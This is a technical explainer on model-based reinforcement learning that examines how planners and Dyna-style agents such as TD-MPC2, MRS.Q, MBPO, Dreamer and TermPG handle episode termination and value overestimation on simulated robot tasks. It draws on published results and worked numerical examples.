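| 3 steps | 3 | 97 |
| 10 steps | 10 | 90 |
| 50 steps | 39 | 61 |
| 100 steps | 63 | 37 |
| 300 steps | 95 | 5 |

An irrecoverable state therefore gets a low value even if the fall is still 50 steps away, so the planner can avoid that state without simulating the fall. But the value estimate has to be accurate, because an error of a few percent is enough to hide a fall 300 steps away.

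### The value function needs termination too

The agent trains Q on recorded steps. For a step with reward r that leads to state s′, it moves its estimate towards the target

r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

If a step ends the episode by termination, the value function's training target should be the reward r alone, as the Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* explains. Repeated training then lowers the value estimates of earlier and earlier states that lead to a fall.

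The fast gait from the earlier example earns 3 per step and falls after 20 steps, so its correct value is about 55, against 100 for the safe gait. If the agent keeps the second term after a fall, the target for the final step includes the value of a fallen robot. No recorded step starts from a fallen robot, so no data correct that value. Suppose the network gives the fallen robot the same value V as a running one. Training then settles where V = 3 + 0.99V, which gives the fast gait a value of 300, three times that of the safe gait.

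A planner that predicts termination would catch this mistake only in the last three steps before the fall. Until then, its plans end before the fall, so it adds the full inflated value.

Dropping the second term gives terminal states a value of zero. According to *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State*, this can make failure look attractive, depending on the reward design, just as zero padding does when ordinary rewards are negative. To avoid this, the paper gives terminal states a deliberately low value.

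The agent can train Q without predicting termination, because the environment signals whether each real step ended the episode. The planner must predict termination because its simulated steps don't include that signal.

### How TD-MPC2 gained an episodic mode

TD-MPC2 and its 2022 predecessor, TD-MPC, were developed on tasks where falls don't end the episode. TD-MPC2's published results cover 104 tasks (39 from the Control Suite, 50 robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, and 15 from two other collections), none of which is a Gym walking task.

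In April 2025, Hansen and colleagues added an optional episodic mode for tasks with termination to TD-MPC2's code, along with basic support for Gymnasium tasks. The mode is off by default to keep results comparable between releases, so users have to turn it on for Hopper.

The 2024 paper on hierarchical world models had already adapted TD-MPC2 to tasks that end when the agent falls. The original evaluation of MR.Q, a model-free agent, used a separate version of TD-MPC2 for tasks with termination. *tdmpc2-jax*, an unofficial version of the TD-MPC2 code by the GitHub user edoust, can optionally predict whether the episode continues.

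### Scoring a three-step plan

MR.Q learns to predict states and rewards, but only because this gives its value function better inputs. It acts through its policy and never plans. Chang and colleagues added planning to MR.Q and, after several further changes, named the result MRS.Q. Their paper prints the procedure that scores a plan. It keeps a running total R, a discount g that starts at 1, and a flag d that should be 1 while the simulated episode continues and 0 afterwards. At each step:

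1. The model predicts the next state, the reward r̃ and a termination signal d̃.
2. The planner adds g × d × r̃ to R.
3. It sets d to 1 − round(d̃).
4. It multiplies g by γ.

After the last step it adds g × d × Q.

The third step mistakenly overwrites d, although its comment reads "Update accumulated termination". Suppose a plan earns 3 per step and the model predicts a fall on the first step, with termination signals of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. The estimated value at the end is 100.

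| | As printed | If d accumulates |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | adds 3, d becomes 0 | adds 3, d becomes 0 |
| Step 2 | adds 0, d returns to 1 | adds 0, d stays 0 |
| Step 3 | adds 2.94, d stays 1 | adds 0, d stays 0 |
| End-of-plan value | adds 97.03 | adds 0 |
| Score | 102.97 | 3 |

A safe plan that earns 1 per step and ends with the same value scores 100, so the procedure as printed selects the fall. Setting d to d × (1 − round(d̃)) corrects this error.

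The mistake may exist only in the printed version, since the comment shows what Chang and colleagues intended. MRS.Q's good scores don't settle this, because the printed procedure also works if the fall comes on the third step, or if the model keeps predicting termination after an earlier fall. The model may well do that, but it has no training data from after a fall, so it isn't guaranteed to.

Rounding causes a separate problem even if d accumulates. If the signal is 0.4 at each of the three steps and the model is right about the risk, the robot has a 22% chance of surviving the plan. But all three signals round to 0, so the plan keeps its full score. Multiplying the score by the predicted chance of survival would account for such risks, but it would also let small false alarms lower every plan's score.

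### Learning from rare terminations

MRS.Q predicts the next state, the reward and termination from a single internal representation. Training moves the termination prediction towards 1 for recorded steps that ended in termination and towards 0 for all others.

Each episode supplies at most one example of termination, and an episode that reaches the time limit supplies none. MRS.Q trains on batches of 256 steps. If one recorded step in 1,000 is terminal and the agent draws steps uniformly at random, 77% of batches contain no termination. A model that always predicts "no termination" would be right 99.9% of the time but useless for avoiding falls. The shortage also gets worse as the robot improves, because it falls less often.

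MRS.Q minimises a weighted sum of its prediction errors. Chang and colleagues raised the weight on termination errors from MR.Q's 0.1 to 1, because accurate values depend on predicting when episodes end. They left the weight on reward errors at 0.1 and raised the weight on state errors from 1 to 20, partly because a new way of encoding states had made those errors smaller. They did not test MRS.Q with the old termination weight, so it is unknown whether raising it helped.

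### Scores with termination prediction

Chang and colleagues compared MRS.Q with TD-MPC2 and three of its extensions, TD-M(PC)², BMPC and BOOM, which train the policy to stay close to the actions the planner chooses. Each agent had a million steps of experience per task, and the scores are averages over ten runs:

| Task | TD-MPC2 | TD-M(PC)² | BMPC | BOOM | MR.Q, no planning | MRS.Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
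| Hopper | 267 | 334 | 32 | 196 | 2,692 | 3,248 |
| Humanoid | 297 | 3,003 | 220 | 1,949 | 10,223 | 10,526 |
| Walker2d | 1,537 | 1,452 | 145 | 1,005 | 6,039 | 5,699 |
| Ant | 1,938 | 3,516 | 5,102 | 4,740 | 6,901 | 7,189 |
| HalfCheetah | 11,188 | 12,419 | 14,319 | 12,289 | 12,939 | 14,649 |

All six agents score fairly close together on HalfCheetah, which never terminates, but the four older planners are far behind on Hopper and Walker2d. BMPC nearly matches MRS.Q on HalfCheetah but scores 145 on Walker2d, where random actions score 3.

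These robots fall quickly. If TD-MPC2's Humanoid earned at least its alive bonus of 5 per step, its episodes lasted at most about 60 steps, or 0.9 seconds. By the same reasoning, BMPC's Hopper episodes lasted at most 32 steps, or about a quarter of a second.

All four older planners almost certainly predicted termination in these tests. Chang and colleagues added termination prediction to the three extensions, following TD-MPC2's implementation. They don't explicitly say that they turned on TD-MPC2's episodic mode, and they report using the default settings, which leave it off. But they chose that version of the code because it handles tasks with and without termination, so they presumably turned the mode on where it was needed.

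A planner can also do well on a terminating task without termination prediction. Chang and colleagues added it to the extensions only for the Gym tasks, so BOOM and TD-M(PC)² ran without it on HumanoidBench. On the version of Walk without robot hands, BOOM scored 814 and TD-M(PC)² scored 807, against 819 for MRS.Q. This is possible because HumanoidBench's reward leaves little phantom reward to count.

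### Does planning help or hurt?

Chang and colleagues also measured how much planning changed each agent's score. They trained TD-MPC2 with and without it, and did the same with MR.Q before making the changes that produced MRS.Q:

| Task | Effect on TD-MPC2 | Effect on MR.Q |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | −784 | −1,990 |
| Humanoid | −351 | −5,693 |
| Walker2d | −1,963 | −5,870 |
| Ant | −1,901 | +166 |
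| HalfCheetah | +6,502 | −8,395 |

The TD-MPC2 column suggests that termination is the problem. Planning hurt on all four tasks that terminate and helped on the one that doesn't. It also helped TD-MPC2 on 11 of 12 Control Suite tasks, where episodes always run to the time limit.

The MR.Q results, however, show that planning can do serious damage for reasons unrelated to termination. Planning cut MR.Q's score on HalfCheetah, a task without termination, by about two-thirds. It also hurt performance on all 12 Control Suite tasks and helped only on Ant, which does terminate.

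Planning is only part of the reason for TD-MPC2's low scores. Without it, TD-MPC2 would have scored about 650 on Humanoid, while MR.Q scored 10,223 without planning. Something in how TD-MPC2 learns its values or policy must also work badly on this task.

Model accuracy doesn't explain when planning hurts. Chang and colleagues compared the predicted scores of plans with their returns in the real simulator. On Hopper, the average error was 13 points for MR.Q and 212 for TD-MPC2, yet planning hurt MR.Q more than TD-MPC2. On Ant, MR.Q's error was 137 points and planning helped slightly.

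### Why planning inflates value estimates

Chang and colleagues conclude that the main problem is overestimation. The agent collects data with the planner's actions but trains its value function on the policy's actions, so it relies on estimates for actions that it hasn't tried:

1. In state s′, the planner chooses an action, and the agent records what follows.
2. To train the value of the previous step, the agent needs Q(s′, π(s′)), the value of the action that the policy would have chosen.
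3. The agent may never have tried that action in a similar state, so the estimate can be badly wrong.
4. The policy learns to pick actions with high estimates, so it favours actions whose errors are upward.

Suppose three untried actions are each worth 50, and the value function estimates them at 35, 48 and 67. The policy picks the third, so the training target for the previous step is about 17 points too high. If the robot followed the policy, it would try that action, get a lower return than predicted and correct the estimate. But the planner chooses the robot's actions, so the robot may never try that one, and the error can persist and spread to earlier states.

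One solution is to run the planner whenever the agent needs a training target, but this would require 256 searches per update because each update uses 256 recorded steps. TD-M(PC)², BMPC and BOOM instead keep the policy close to the planner. Chang and colleagues argue that this gives the policy an unstable target, because they found that the planner's choices change much more during training than the policy's.

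The researchers tested their explanation by comparing value estimates with the returns the agents later collected. Adding planning to MR.Q caused overestimation on nearly every task, with the least on Ant, the only task where planning helped. For TD-MPC2, overestimation remained high on the five tasks where planning hurt: Ant, Hopper, Humanoid, Walker2d and a Control Suite task in which a simulated dog has to stand.

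This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the error is a percentage of the true return. If a robot falls early and its true return is 20, an estimate of 60 is 200% too high. The same 40-point error is only 40% for a robot with a return of 100. Overestimation can cause early falls, but early falls can also raise the percentage error. A better test is to change the value estimates and see whether performance improves.

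### Taking the lowest of ten estimates

MRS.Q trains ten value functions and uses their lowest estimate, both in training targets and when it scores plans. TD-MPC2 has five value functions. It uses the lower estimate from two chosen at random in training, and an average when it scores plans.

The lowest estimate penalizes disagreement. Suppose the ten value functions roughly agree on a safe plan, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 2. They disagree about an unfamiliar plan, which is really worth 60, with an average of 112 and a standard deviation of 20. If the estimates follow independent bell curves, the expected scores are:

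| Score used | Safe plan | Unfamiliar plan |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 100 | 112 |
| Lower of two | 99 | 101 |
| Lowest of ten | 97 | 81 |

The planner chooses the safe plan only when it uses the lowest of ten value estimates. This method can't correct an error that all ten share, and they will share some errors because all ten are learned from the same data.

Chang and colleagues then changed one part of MRS.Q at a time. On the Gym tasks, a score of 0 matches random actions and 1 matches TD3. On the other benchmarks, a score of 1 means 1,000 points.

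| Change to MRS.Q | Gym | Control Suite | HumanoidBench, no hands | HumanoidBench, with hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (score) | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| 2 value functions | −0.63 | −0.04 | −0.18 | −0.40 |
| 5 value functions | −0.37 | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.13 |
| 20 value functions | −0.05 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Lower of two chosen at random from the ten | −0.49 | +0.01 | −0.05 | −0.19 |
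| Average of the ten when scoring plans | −0.33 | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.19 |

The Gym figure in the last row appears to be wrong. Chang and colleagues' scores for the five individual tasks give a drop of 0.72, which would make this the most harmful change on Gym.

Caution hardly matters on the Control Suite. Chang and colleagues suggest that this may be because its rewards are smoother and its episodes don't end early. But the benchmarks also differ in their robots and rewards, so a comparison within Gym is more informative:

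| Task | Change with 2 value functions | Change with the average when scoring plans |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | +1% | −10% |
| Ant | −13% | −21% |
| Hopper | −53% | −42% |
| Humanoid | −58% | −74% |
| Walker2d | −82% | −78% |

The extra caution matters least on HalfCheetah and most for the robots that have to keep their balance. Ant is in between, which is consistent with its four legs and tolerant termination rule. An overrated action slows HalfCheetah somewhat, but on Walker2d it can end the episode early. With only five runs per variant, small differences mean little. For example, HalfCheetah scored 11,574 with five value functions, lower than with either two or ten.

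These results also help explain why planning hurt MR.Q so badly on HalfCheetah. With two value functions each, MR.Q with planning scored 4,544 there and MRS.Q scored 14,778. The improvement must therefore have come from changes other than extra value functions, such as removing random noise from the robot's actions or keeping the model's multi-step predictions more stable. On Humanoid, MR.Q with planning and MRS.Q with two value functions scored about the same (4,531 and 4,425), and using ten value functions instead of two raised MRS.Q's score to 10,526. So planning seems to have failed on these two tasks for different reasons, and HalfCheetah is weaker evidence against a link with termination than it first appears.

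### Caution alone does not repair TD-MPC2

If overestimation were TD-MPC2's only problem, the same fix should rescue it. Chang and colleagues gave TD-MPC2 ten value functions and used the lowest estimate:

| Task | TD-MPC2 | With the lowest of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 267 | 237 |
| Humanoid | 297 | 319 |
| Walker2d | 1,537 | 1,236 |
| Ant | 1,938 | 4,412 |
| HalfCheetah | 11,188 | 9,024 |

The average Gym score rose by 0.07 on the scale where 1 matches TD3, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.21. Almost all the gain came from Ant. The averages on the other benchmarks rose by 0.02 to 0.11, with the largest gain on HumanoidBench with hands.

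TD-MPC2 still fails on Hopper and Humanoid even with termination prediction and cautious value estimates. MRS.Q has an advantage because it builds on MR.Q, which already did well on the Gym tasks without planning. Chang and colleagues didn't test which of the remaining differences between TD-MPC2 and MRS.Q matter, or how accurately either agent predicts termination.

Planning also adds little to MRS.Q on these tasks. Its average Gym score is 1.54, against 1.46 for MR.Q, which doesn't plan, and the confidence intervals overlap. Even this small gain may come from MRS.Q's other changes, because Chang and colleagues don't report results for MRS.Q without planning. On the Control Suite, MRS.Q scored slightly lower than MR.Q (0.81 against 0.84). Training MRS.Q on HalfCheetah took 53 hours, compared with 10 for MR.Q and 16 for MR.Q with ten value functions.

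The advantage is much larger on HumanoidBench with hands, where MRS.Q scored 0.58 and MR.Q 0.31. Part of that advantage may come from MR.Q holding each action for two steps, while MRS.Q chose a new one at every step.

### Averaging over several models

*EfficientTDMPC* (Evers, 2026) also treats unreliable plan scores as the central problem in this family of planners, but relies more on averaging. The agent runs each plan through several learned dynamics models. After every simulated step, it estimates the plan's return as the rewards so far plus a learned value. It averages these estimates over all models and steps, so that a plan isn't chosen just because one model's error favours it.

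Averaging scores across models could also make the effect of rounding less all-or-nothing. Suppose five models each predicted whether the episode would end, and a plan was worth 100 if the robot survived. If two of the models predicted an immediate fall, the average score would be about 60. With a single model, the planner would score the plan at either 100 or almost nothing.

Evers reports the best results so far on the hard Control Suite tasks and a hard subset of HumanoidBench, and results equal to the best on the easy Control Suite tasks. Of these 35 tasks, 28 come from the Control Suite, and none is a Gym walking task. The averages therefore mostly measure control without early termination and don't show whether the method would fix TD-MPC2's failures on Hopper and Humanoid.

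Evers tested caution in one experiment. The agent regularly replans from stored states to refresh its training targets, and in this step Evers lowered the scores of plans when the models disagreed. Moderate caution improved walking for a humanoid with hands, where a fall can end the episode. It had mixed effects on a reaching task, and strong caution made a simulated dog run worse; neither of these tasks ends early. This matches the pattern Chang and colleagues found, but the three tasks also differ in bodies and rewards, so termination may not be the reason for the different results.

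## Do agents that train a policy inside the model avoid the problem?

Training a policy inside the model does not automatically avoid the problem. The policy can learn about falls far beyond a planner's horizon, but if the simulated episodes continue after a fall, it learns to seek reward that it could not collect in the real environment. Two influential designs, MBPO and Dreamer, therefore include termination in the simulated data, MBPO with a hand-written rule and Dreamer with a learned prediction.

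### Learning from imagined experience

Researchers call these agents Dyna-style, after an algorithm that Richard Sutton published in 1990. They repeat four steps:

1. The agent acts in the real environment and records what happens.
2. It fits a model to the recorded steps.
3. It runs its current policy in the model, which produces imagined experience.
4. A model-free algorithm uses the imagined experience to improve the policy.

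The trained policy picks each action without a search. In the 2019 benchmark, all three Dyna-style agents chose actions fast enough for real-time control, but PETS did not. The drawback is that a policy doesn't replan. When Wang and colleagues added strong noise to HalfCheetah's observations, PETS lost a third of its score and the Dyna-style agent ME-TRPO lost four-fifths.

In the earlier example with two gaits, suppose each imagined episode lasts up to 1,000 steps. If the episodes stop at a fall, the fast gait earns 60 and the safe gait 1,000, so the policy learns the safe one. A planner with a 30-step horizon would choose the fast gait even if it also ended its imagined trajectories at a fall. If the imagined episodes continue after a fall, the fast gait earns 3,000. Long imagined episodes fix the short look-ahead, but they increase the phantom reward when termination is ignored.

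Agents that imagine only a few steps at a time use a value function to estimate the return after those steps, so its training targets have to account for termination. Including real data that handles termination correctly may not be enough. Suppose 95% of the training examples are imagined and ignore termination, while the other 5% are real and handle it correctly. The network fits the average of the two targets. If it also gives a fallen robot the same value as a running one, the fast gait's value settles at about 245 when γ is 0.99. The correct value is 55, and the safe gait's value is 100. The safe gait would have the higher estimated value only if fewer than about 55% of the examples ignored termination.

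### Scores in the 2019 benchmark

Wang and colleagues tested three Dyna-style agents. ME-TRPO trains its policy in an ensemble of models with TRPO, a model-free algorithm. SLBO is a variant whose model learns to predict several steps at once, and MB-MPO trains a policy that can adapt quickly to any model in its ensemble. These are the mean scores after 200,000 steps on the tasks with early termination:

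| Agent | Ant | Hopper | Walker2D | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 125 | 13 | −3 | 51 |
| ME-TRPO | 43 | 5 | −10 | 73 |
| MB-MPO | 30 | 8 | −10 | 73 |
| SLBO | 200 | 806 | 208 | 1,377 |
| TRPO, no model | 117 | 237 | 230 | 290 |
| SAC, no model | 2,013 | 1,816 | 2,216 | 1,794 |

ME-TRPO and MB-MPO learned almost nothing, although ME-TRPO had made some progress on the version of Hopper that never terminates, where it scored 1,273. SLBO did much better than TRPO on Hopper and Humanoid, which suggests that imagined experience can help on terminating tasks. Its Humanoid score was the highest of any agent with a learned model.

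SAC still beat SLBO on all four tasks, but neither kept the Humanoid upright for long. If the robot earned at least its alive bonus of 5 per step, SLBO's episodes lasted at most 275 steps (about four seconds) and SAC's at most 359.

Wang and colleagues searched over settings for ME-TRPO and SLBO, including whether to terminate imagined episodes. They recommend not terminating them and making them 1,000 steps long. The recommendation is meant to work across the whole benchmark, where most tasks never terminate, so it isn't general advice to ignore termination. The reported scores come from the best settings in the search, so we can't tell from them whether SLBO terminated imagined episodes on Hopper or Humanoid.

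Terminating long imagined episodes could plausibly hurt because wrongly predicted falls would end safe episodes early. If the model makes this error on 0.1% of steps, only 37% of safe episodes reach step 1,000. At 1%, almost none do, and the policy gets little credit for walking safely. Leaving termination out may also have done less harm than in the two-gait example, because the benchmark's rewards already favour an upright body. Wang and colleagues didn't test these explanations, and they ran their five schemes only on PETS.

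### MBPO starts from real states

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced model-based policy optimization (MBPO). MBPO picks recorded states at random and runs the current policy from each of them for k steps in the model, rather than simulating whole episodes. SAC then trains on the results.

MBPO's model predicts the next state and the reward but not termination. The published code checks every predicted state against a termination rule hand-written for each task and stops the rollout if the state meets the rule.

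Starting rollouts from recorded states makes falls easier to learn about. The records include the last state before every real fall, so the policy can learn from a fall that the model predicts in a single step. If the model predicts a fall wrongly, it spoils only one short rollout, whereas in a full episode the same error could remove hundreds of steps. The value function carries the effect of a fall back to earlier states.

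The choice of k is a compromise. Janner and colleagues prove a lower bound on the policy's real return, which equals its return in this mixed scheme minus an error term. With constant factors removed, the error term is

ε_π γᵏ / (1 − γ) + k ε_m

Here ε_π measures how much the policy has changed since it collected the data, and ε_m is the model's error per step under the new policy. One more imagined step lowers the first part by ε_π γᵏ and raises the second by ε_m, so it helps only while ε_π γᵏ is larger than ε_m. With γ = 0.99, the best number of imagined steps is 69 if ε_m is half of ε_π, 11 if ε_m is nine-tenths of ε_π, and zero if the two are equal.

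In practice, short rollouts worked well. On Hopper, the best schedule gradually lengthened them from 1 step to 15, but single-step rollouts still gave much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but training on them produced a worse policy. Rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate to be useful.

MBPO learned much faster than SAC. On the standard 1,000-step version of Ant, it took 300,000 steps to reach the score that SAC reached in 3 million. PETS had difficulty with Ant in these tests too.

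Janner and colleagues also checked whether the policy exploited errors in the model. On Hopper, returns in the model closely tracked real returns, and across the other tasks the model tended to underestimate them. This is encouraging, because a policy that exploited the model's errors would earn higher returns in the model than in the real environment. But they didn't run MBPO without its termination rule, so the experiments don't show how much the rule contributes.

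### Dreamer predicts whether the episode continues

Dreamer is a family of agents that learn a compressed internal state and simulate experience entirely within it. DreamerV3 predicts the reward and a continuation flag from this state (*When in Doubt, Think Slow*, 2024). The flag is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends. The policy and the value function then learn only from the simulated experience (*MuDreamer*, 2024).

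Write c_t for the predicted chance that the episode continues after imagined step t. The training target for the value function is

R_t = r_t + γ c_t [(1 − λ) V_{t+1} + λ R_{t+1}]

V_{t+1} is the value estimate for the next imagined state. The setting λ, which *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) puts at 0.95, balances that estimate against the rewards imagined further ahead. If λ were 1, a reward n steps ahead would have the weight

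γⁿ × c_t × c_{t+1} × … × c_{t+n−1}

This is the usual discount multiplied by the predicted chance of surviving until then. A fall predicted with certainty makes one of the factors zero, which removes everything after the fall, just as zero padding does.

Unlike a hard cut-off, the formula also accounts for small risks. Suppose the fast gait still earns 3 per step but now has a constant chance of falling at each step. With γ = 0.99, its value is about 151 if the risk is 1%, 101 if it is 2%, and 50 if it is 5%. The safe gait is worth 100, so the policy should choose the fast gait only when the risk is below about 2%. The predicted risk must therefore be accurate to within a few percentage points. If the true risk is 5% and the model predicts 1%, the policy learns the fast gait. MRS.Q's planner would round all of these risks to zero.

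The continuation factor is easy to omit when copying the formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prints the equation with γ alone, although its sample code multiplies γ by zero when an episode ends. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also omits the factor from the equation. A programmer who worked only from these equations would build an agent that ignores termination.

There is little evidence on how well Dreamer's predictor handles falls. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) points out that DreamerV3's developers did not test it in Gym. The paper credits DreamerV3 with state-of-the-art sample efficiency on the Control Suite, but falls don't end episodes there, so the correct continue flag on its walking tasks is always 1. DreamerV2 surpassed human performance on Atari games, where episodes do end, but that result doesn't isolate the predictor's contribution.

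### What happens when termination is removed from Hopper?

In *Can we hop in general?*, Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) compared agents on three versions of Hopper: the standard Gym task, the same task without termination, and the Control Suite's Hopper. They ran each agent with 30 random seeds, compared with four in the 2019 benchmark. Besides SAC and MBPO, they tested ALM (Aligned Latent Models), which trains its policy on imagined sequences of compressed states.

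| Agent | Gym Hopper | Gym Hopper without termination | Control Suite Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | learns | about the same | struggles |
| ALM | learns | about the same | earns no reward |
| MBPO | learns | struggles | earns no reward |

The middle column is the most informative because the body and the task stay the same. The task there has no termination, so ignoring termination can't explain MBPO's difficulty. A more likely cause is that the agent now spends many steps on the ground, so its model has to learn how a fallen body moves, and many imagined rollouts start from fallen states. MBPO would also struggle if its imagined rollouts kept the old termination rule after the real task had dropped it. Neither explanation shows why ALM, which also learns from a model, coped well.

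Voelcker and colleagues conclude that termination doesn't explain most of the gap between the Gym and Control Suite versions. The Control Suite's Hopper has an extra joint and earns zero reward once it topples. TD-MPC2 does well on this version, so the task isn't too hard for all model-based agents.

Termination can also affect what an agent learns without any reward. DIAYN, for example, tries to learn a set of behaviours that are easy to tell apart. Its developers had obtained a variety of moving skills on the Gym Hopper. When Voelcker and colleagues ran it on the Control Suite version, it learned to drop straight into different motionless poses. These poses are also easy to tell apart, and this version doesn't end the episode when the robot topples.

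### Other reasons for MBPO's failures

In Barkley and Fridovich-Keil's 2024 experiments, MBPO struggled on several Control Suite tasks besides Hopper. It matched or beat SAC on six Gym tasks, but on six of 15 Control Suite tasks it never did better than a random policy. ALM showed the same pattern.

They then replaced MBPO's learned model with the real simulator. This helped, but on four of the six tasks they tested, MBPO still didn't consistently learn faster than SAC. Neither model error nor a missed termination can explain that result, because the model was perfect and these tasks don't terminate. Part of the cause was that MBPO makes 20 updates for every real step, compared with one for SAC, which can leave a network less able to learn. Periodically resetting the policy and value networks helped on some tasks, but SAC improved even more with the same resets.

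A year later, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, traced most of the failures to two faults in how the model learns:

- The model predicts the next state and the reward together, without putting them on a common scale. On a task where a humanoid has to stand, errors in the state swamped errors in the reward, and the predicted rewards collapsed towards zero. Since 95% of the training data were imagined, the value function learned that nothing was worth doing.
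- The model predicts the change in the state instead of the next state itself. On the same task, this made its predictions much more uncertain.

Correcting both faults let MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven tasks now counted as failures, without lowering its scores in Gym. Correcting only one fault left its returns low. The two exceptions were the Control Suite's Hopper tasks. Removing the robot's touch sensor, whose readings jump abruptly, let the corrected agent match SAC at standing but not at hopping.

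The tasks had no termination before or after these corrections, so termination can't have caused the failures that the corrections fixed. MBPO's better results in Gym are therefore not evidence that it needs early termination. The results on the Gym Hopper without termination are better evidence, but they cover only one task, and Barkley and Fridovich-Keil didn't try their corrections on it.

The same experiments also suggest that discarding imagined data when the models disagree is not enough. M2AC and MACURA, two relatives of MBPO that do this, both failed on the standing humanoid until they received the same two corrections. Models that share a fault can agree on a wrong prediction, so they could all miss the same fall.

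### When an outside observer ends the episode

So far, termination has depended only on the robot's current state, so a programmer could write the rule. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, consider a harder case, in which an outside observer ends the episode for reasons the agent has to infer. Their example is a passenger who puts up with a few bad manoeuvres in a self-driving car and then stops the ride.

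In their model, every action has a hidden cost c, and the costs add up. The chance that the observer ends the episode at step h is

ρ(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_h − b), where ρ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The constant b sets how much cost the observer tolerates. Suppose b = 4 and each mistake costs 1. The chance of termination at each step is then 1.8% with no mistakes, 12% after two, 50% after four and 88% after six. The risk at the same position on the road can therefore be low or high, depending on what happened earlier. A rule based only on the current state can't capture this, but Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that the agent needs to remember only the total cost C, not the whole history.

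The agent, called TermPG, learns the costs from when episodes end. Each step on which the observer does nothing is also evidence, so an episode that ends at step 50 gives 49 examples of continuing and one of stopping. TermPG fits three networks to these examples and uses the lowest of their cost estimates.

TermPG then replaces the fixed discount with the estimated chance of survival:

γ_h = 1 − ρ(C_h − b)

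If the car earns 1 point per step and makes no further mistakes, its expected return is about 56 with a clean record and 8.4 after two mistakes. The value drops as soon as the mistakes happen, long before the passenger stops the ride. This discount has the same role as Dreamer's γc_t, but it depends explicitly on past costs.

TermPG takes the lowest cost estimate, which is optimistic, whereas MRS.Q takes the lowest value estimate to be cautious. TermPG can probably be optimistic because its policy trains on real episodes. If the agent underestimates a risk, it takes the risk, the observer stops it, and the estimate improves. Because the policy trains on real episodes, TermPG's experiments test the survival discount but not training on imagined experience.

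Tennenholtz and colleagues built a driving game in which a car earns reward for overtaking on a five-lane road. In one version, the hidden costs come from collecting coins. In the other, a network imitates human passengers, based on 512 examples in which five people stopped a ride that made them uncomfortable. The table gives means over five runs:

| Agent | Coins | Imitated passengers |
|---|---|---|
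| Ordinary policy training | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| With a memory of past steps | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| With a fixed termination penalty | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| TermPG | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| TermPG without the survival discount | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| TermPG with a penalty for estimated costs | 6.0 | 11.8 |

TermPG clearly beat the fixed penalty on coins, by about 47%, though the paper's text describes its reward as double that of the best alternative. With imitated passengers, its lead over the fixed penalty was smaller than the spread between runs. Removing the survival discount lowered the score in both versions and in all four of the small arcade games tested. Removing optimism lowered the score to 7.8 on coins but raised it to 8.8 with imitated passengers.

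The ordinary agent received no phantom reward, since its real episodes stopped when the observer ended them. But it couldn't tell how close the observer was to stopping it. A planner facing such an observer would have the same difficulty. Even if it predicted the road perfectly, it would have to track the accumulated cost through every simulated step to know when to stop counting reward.
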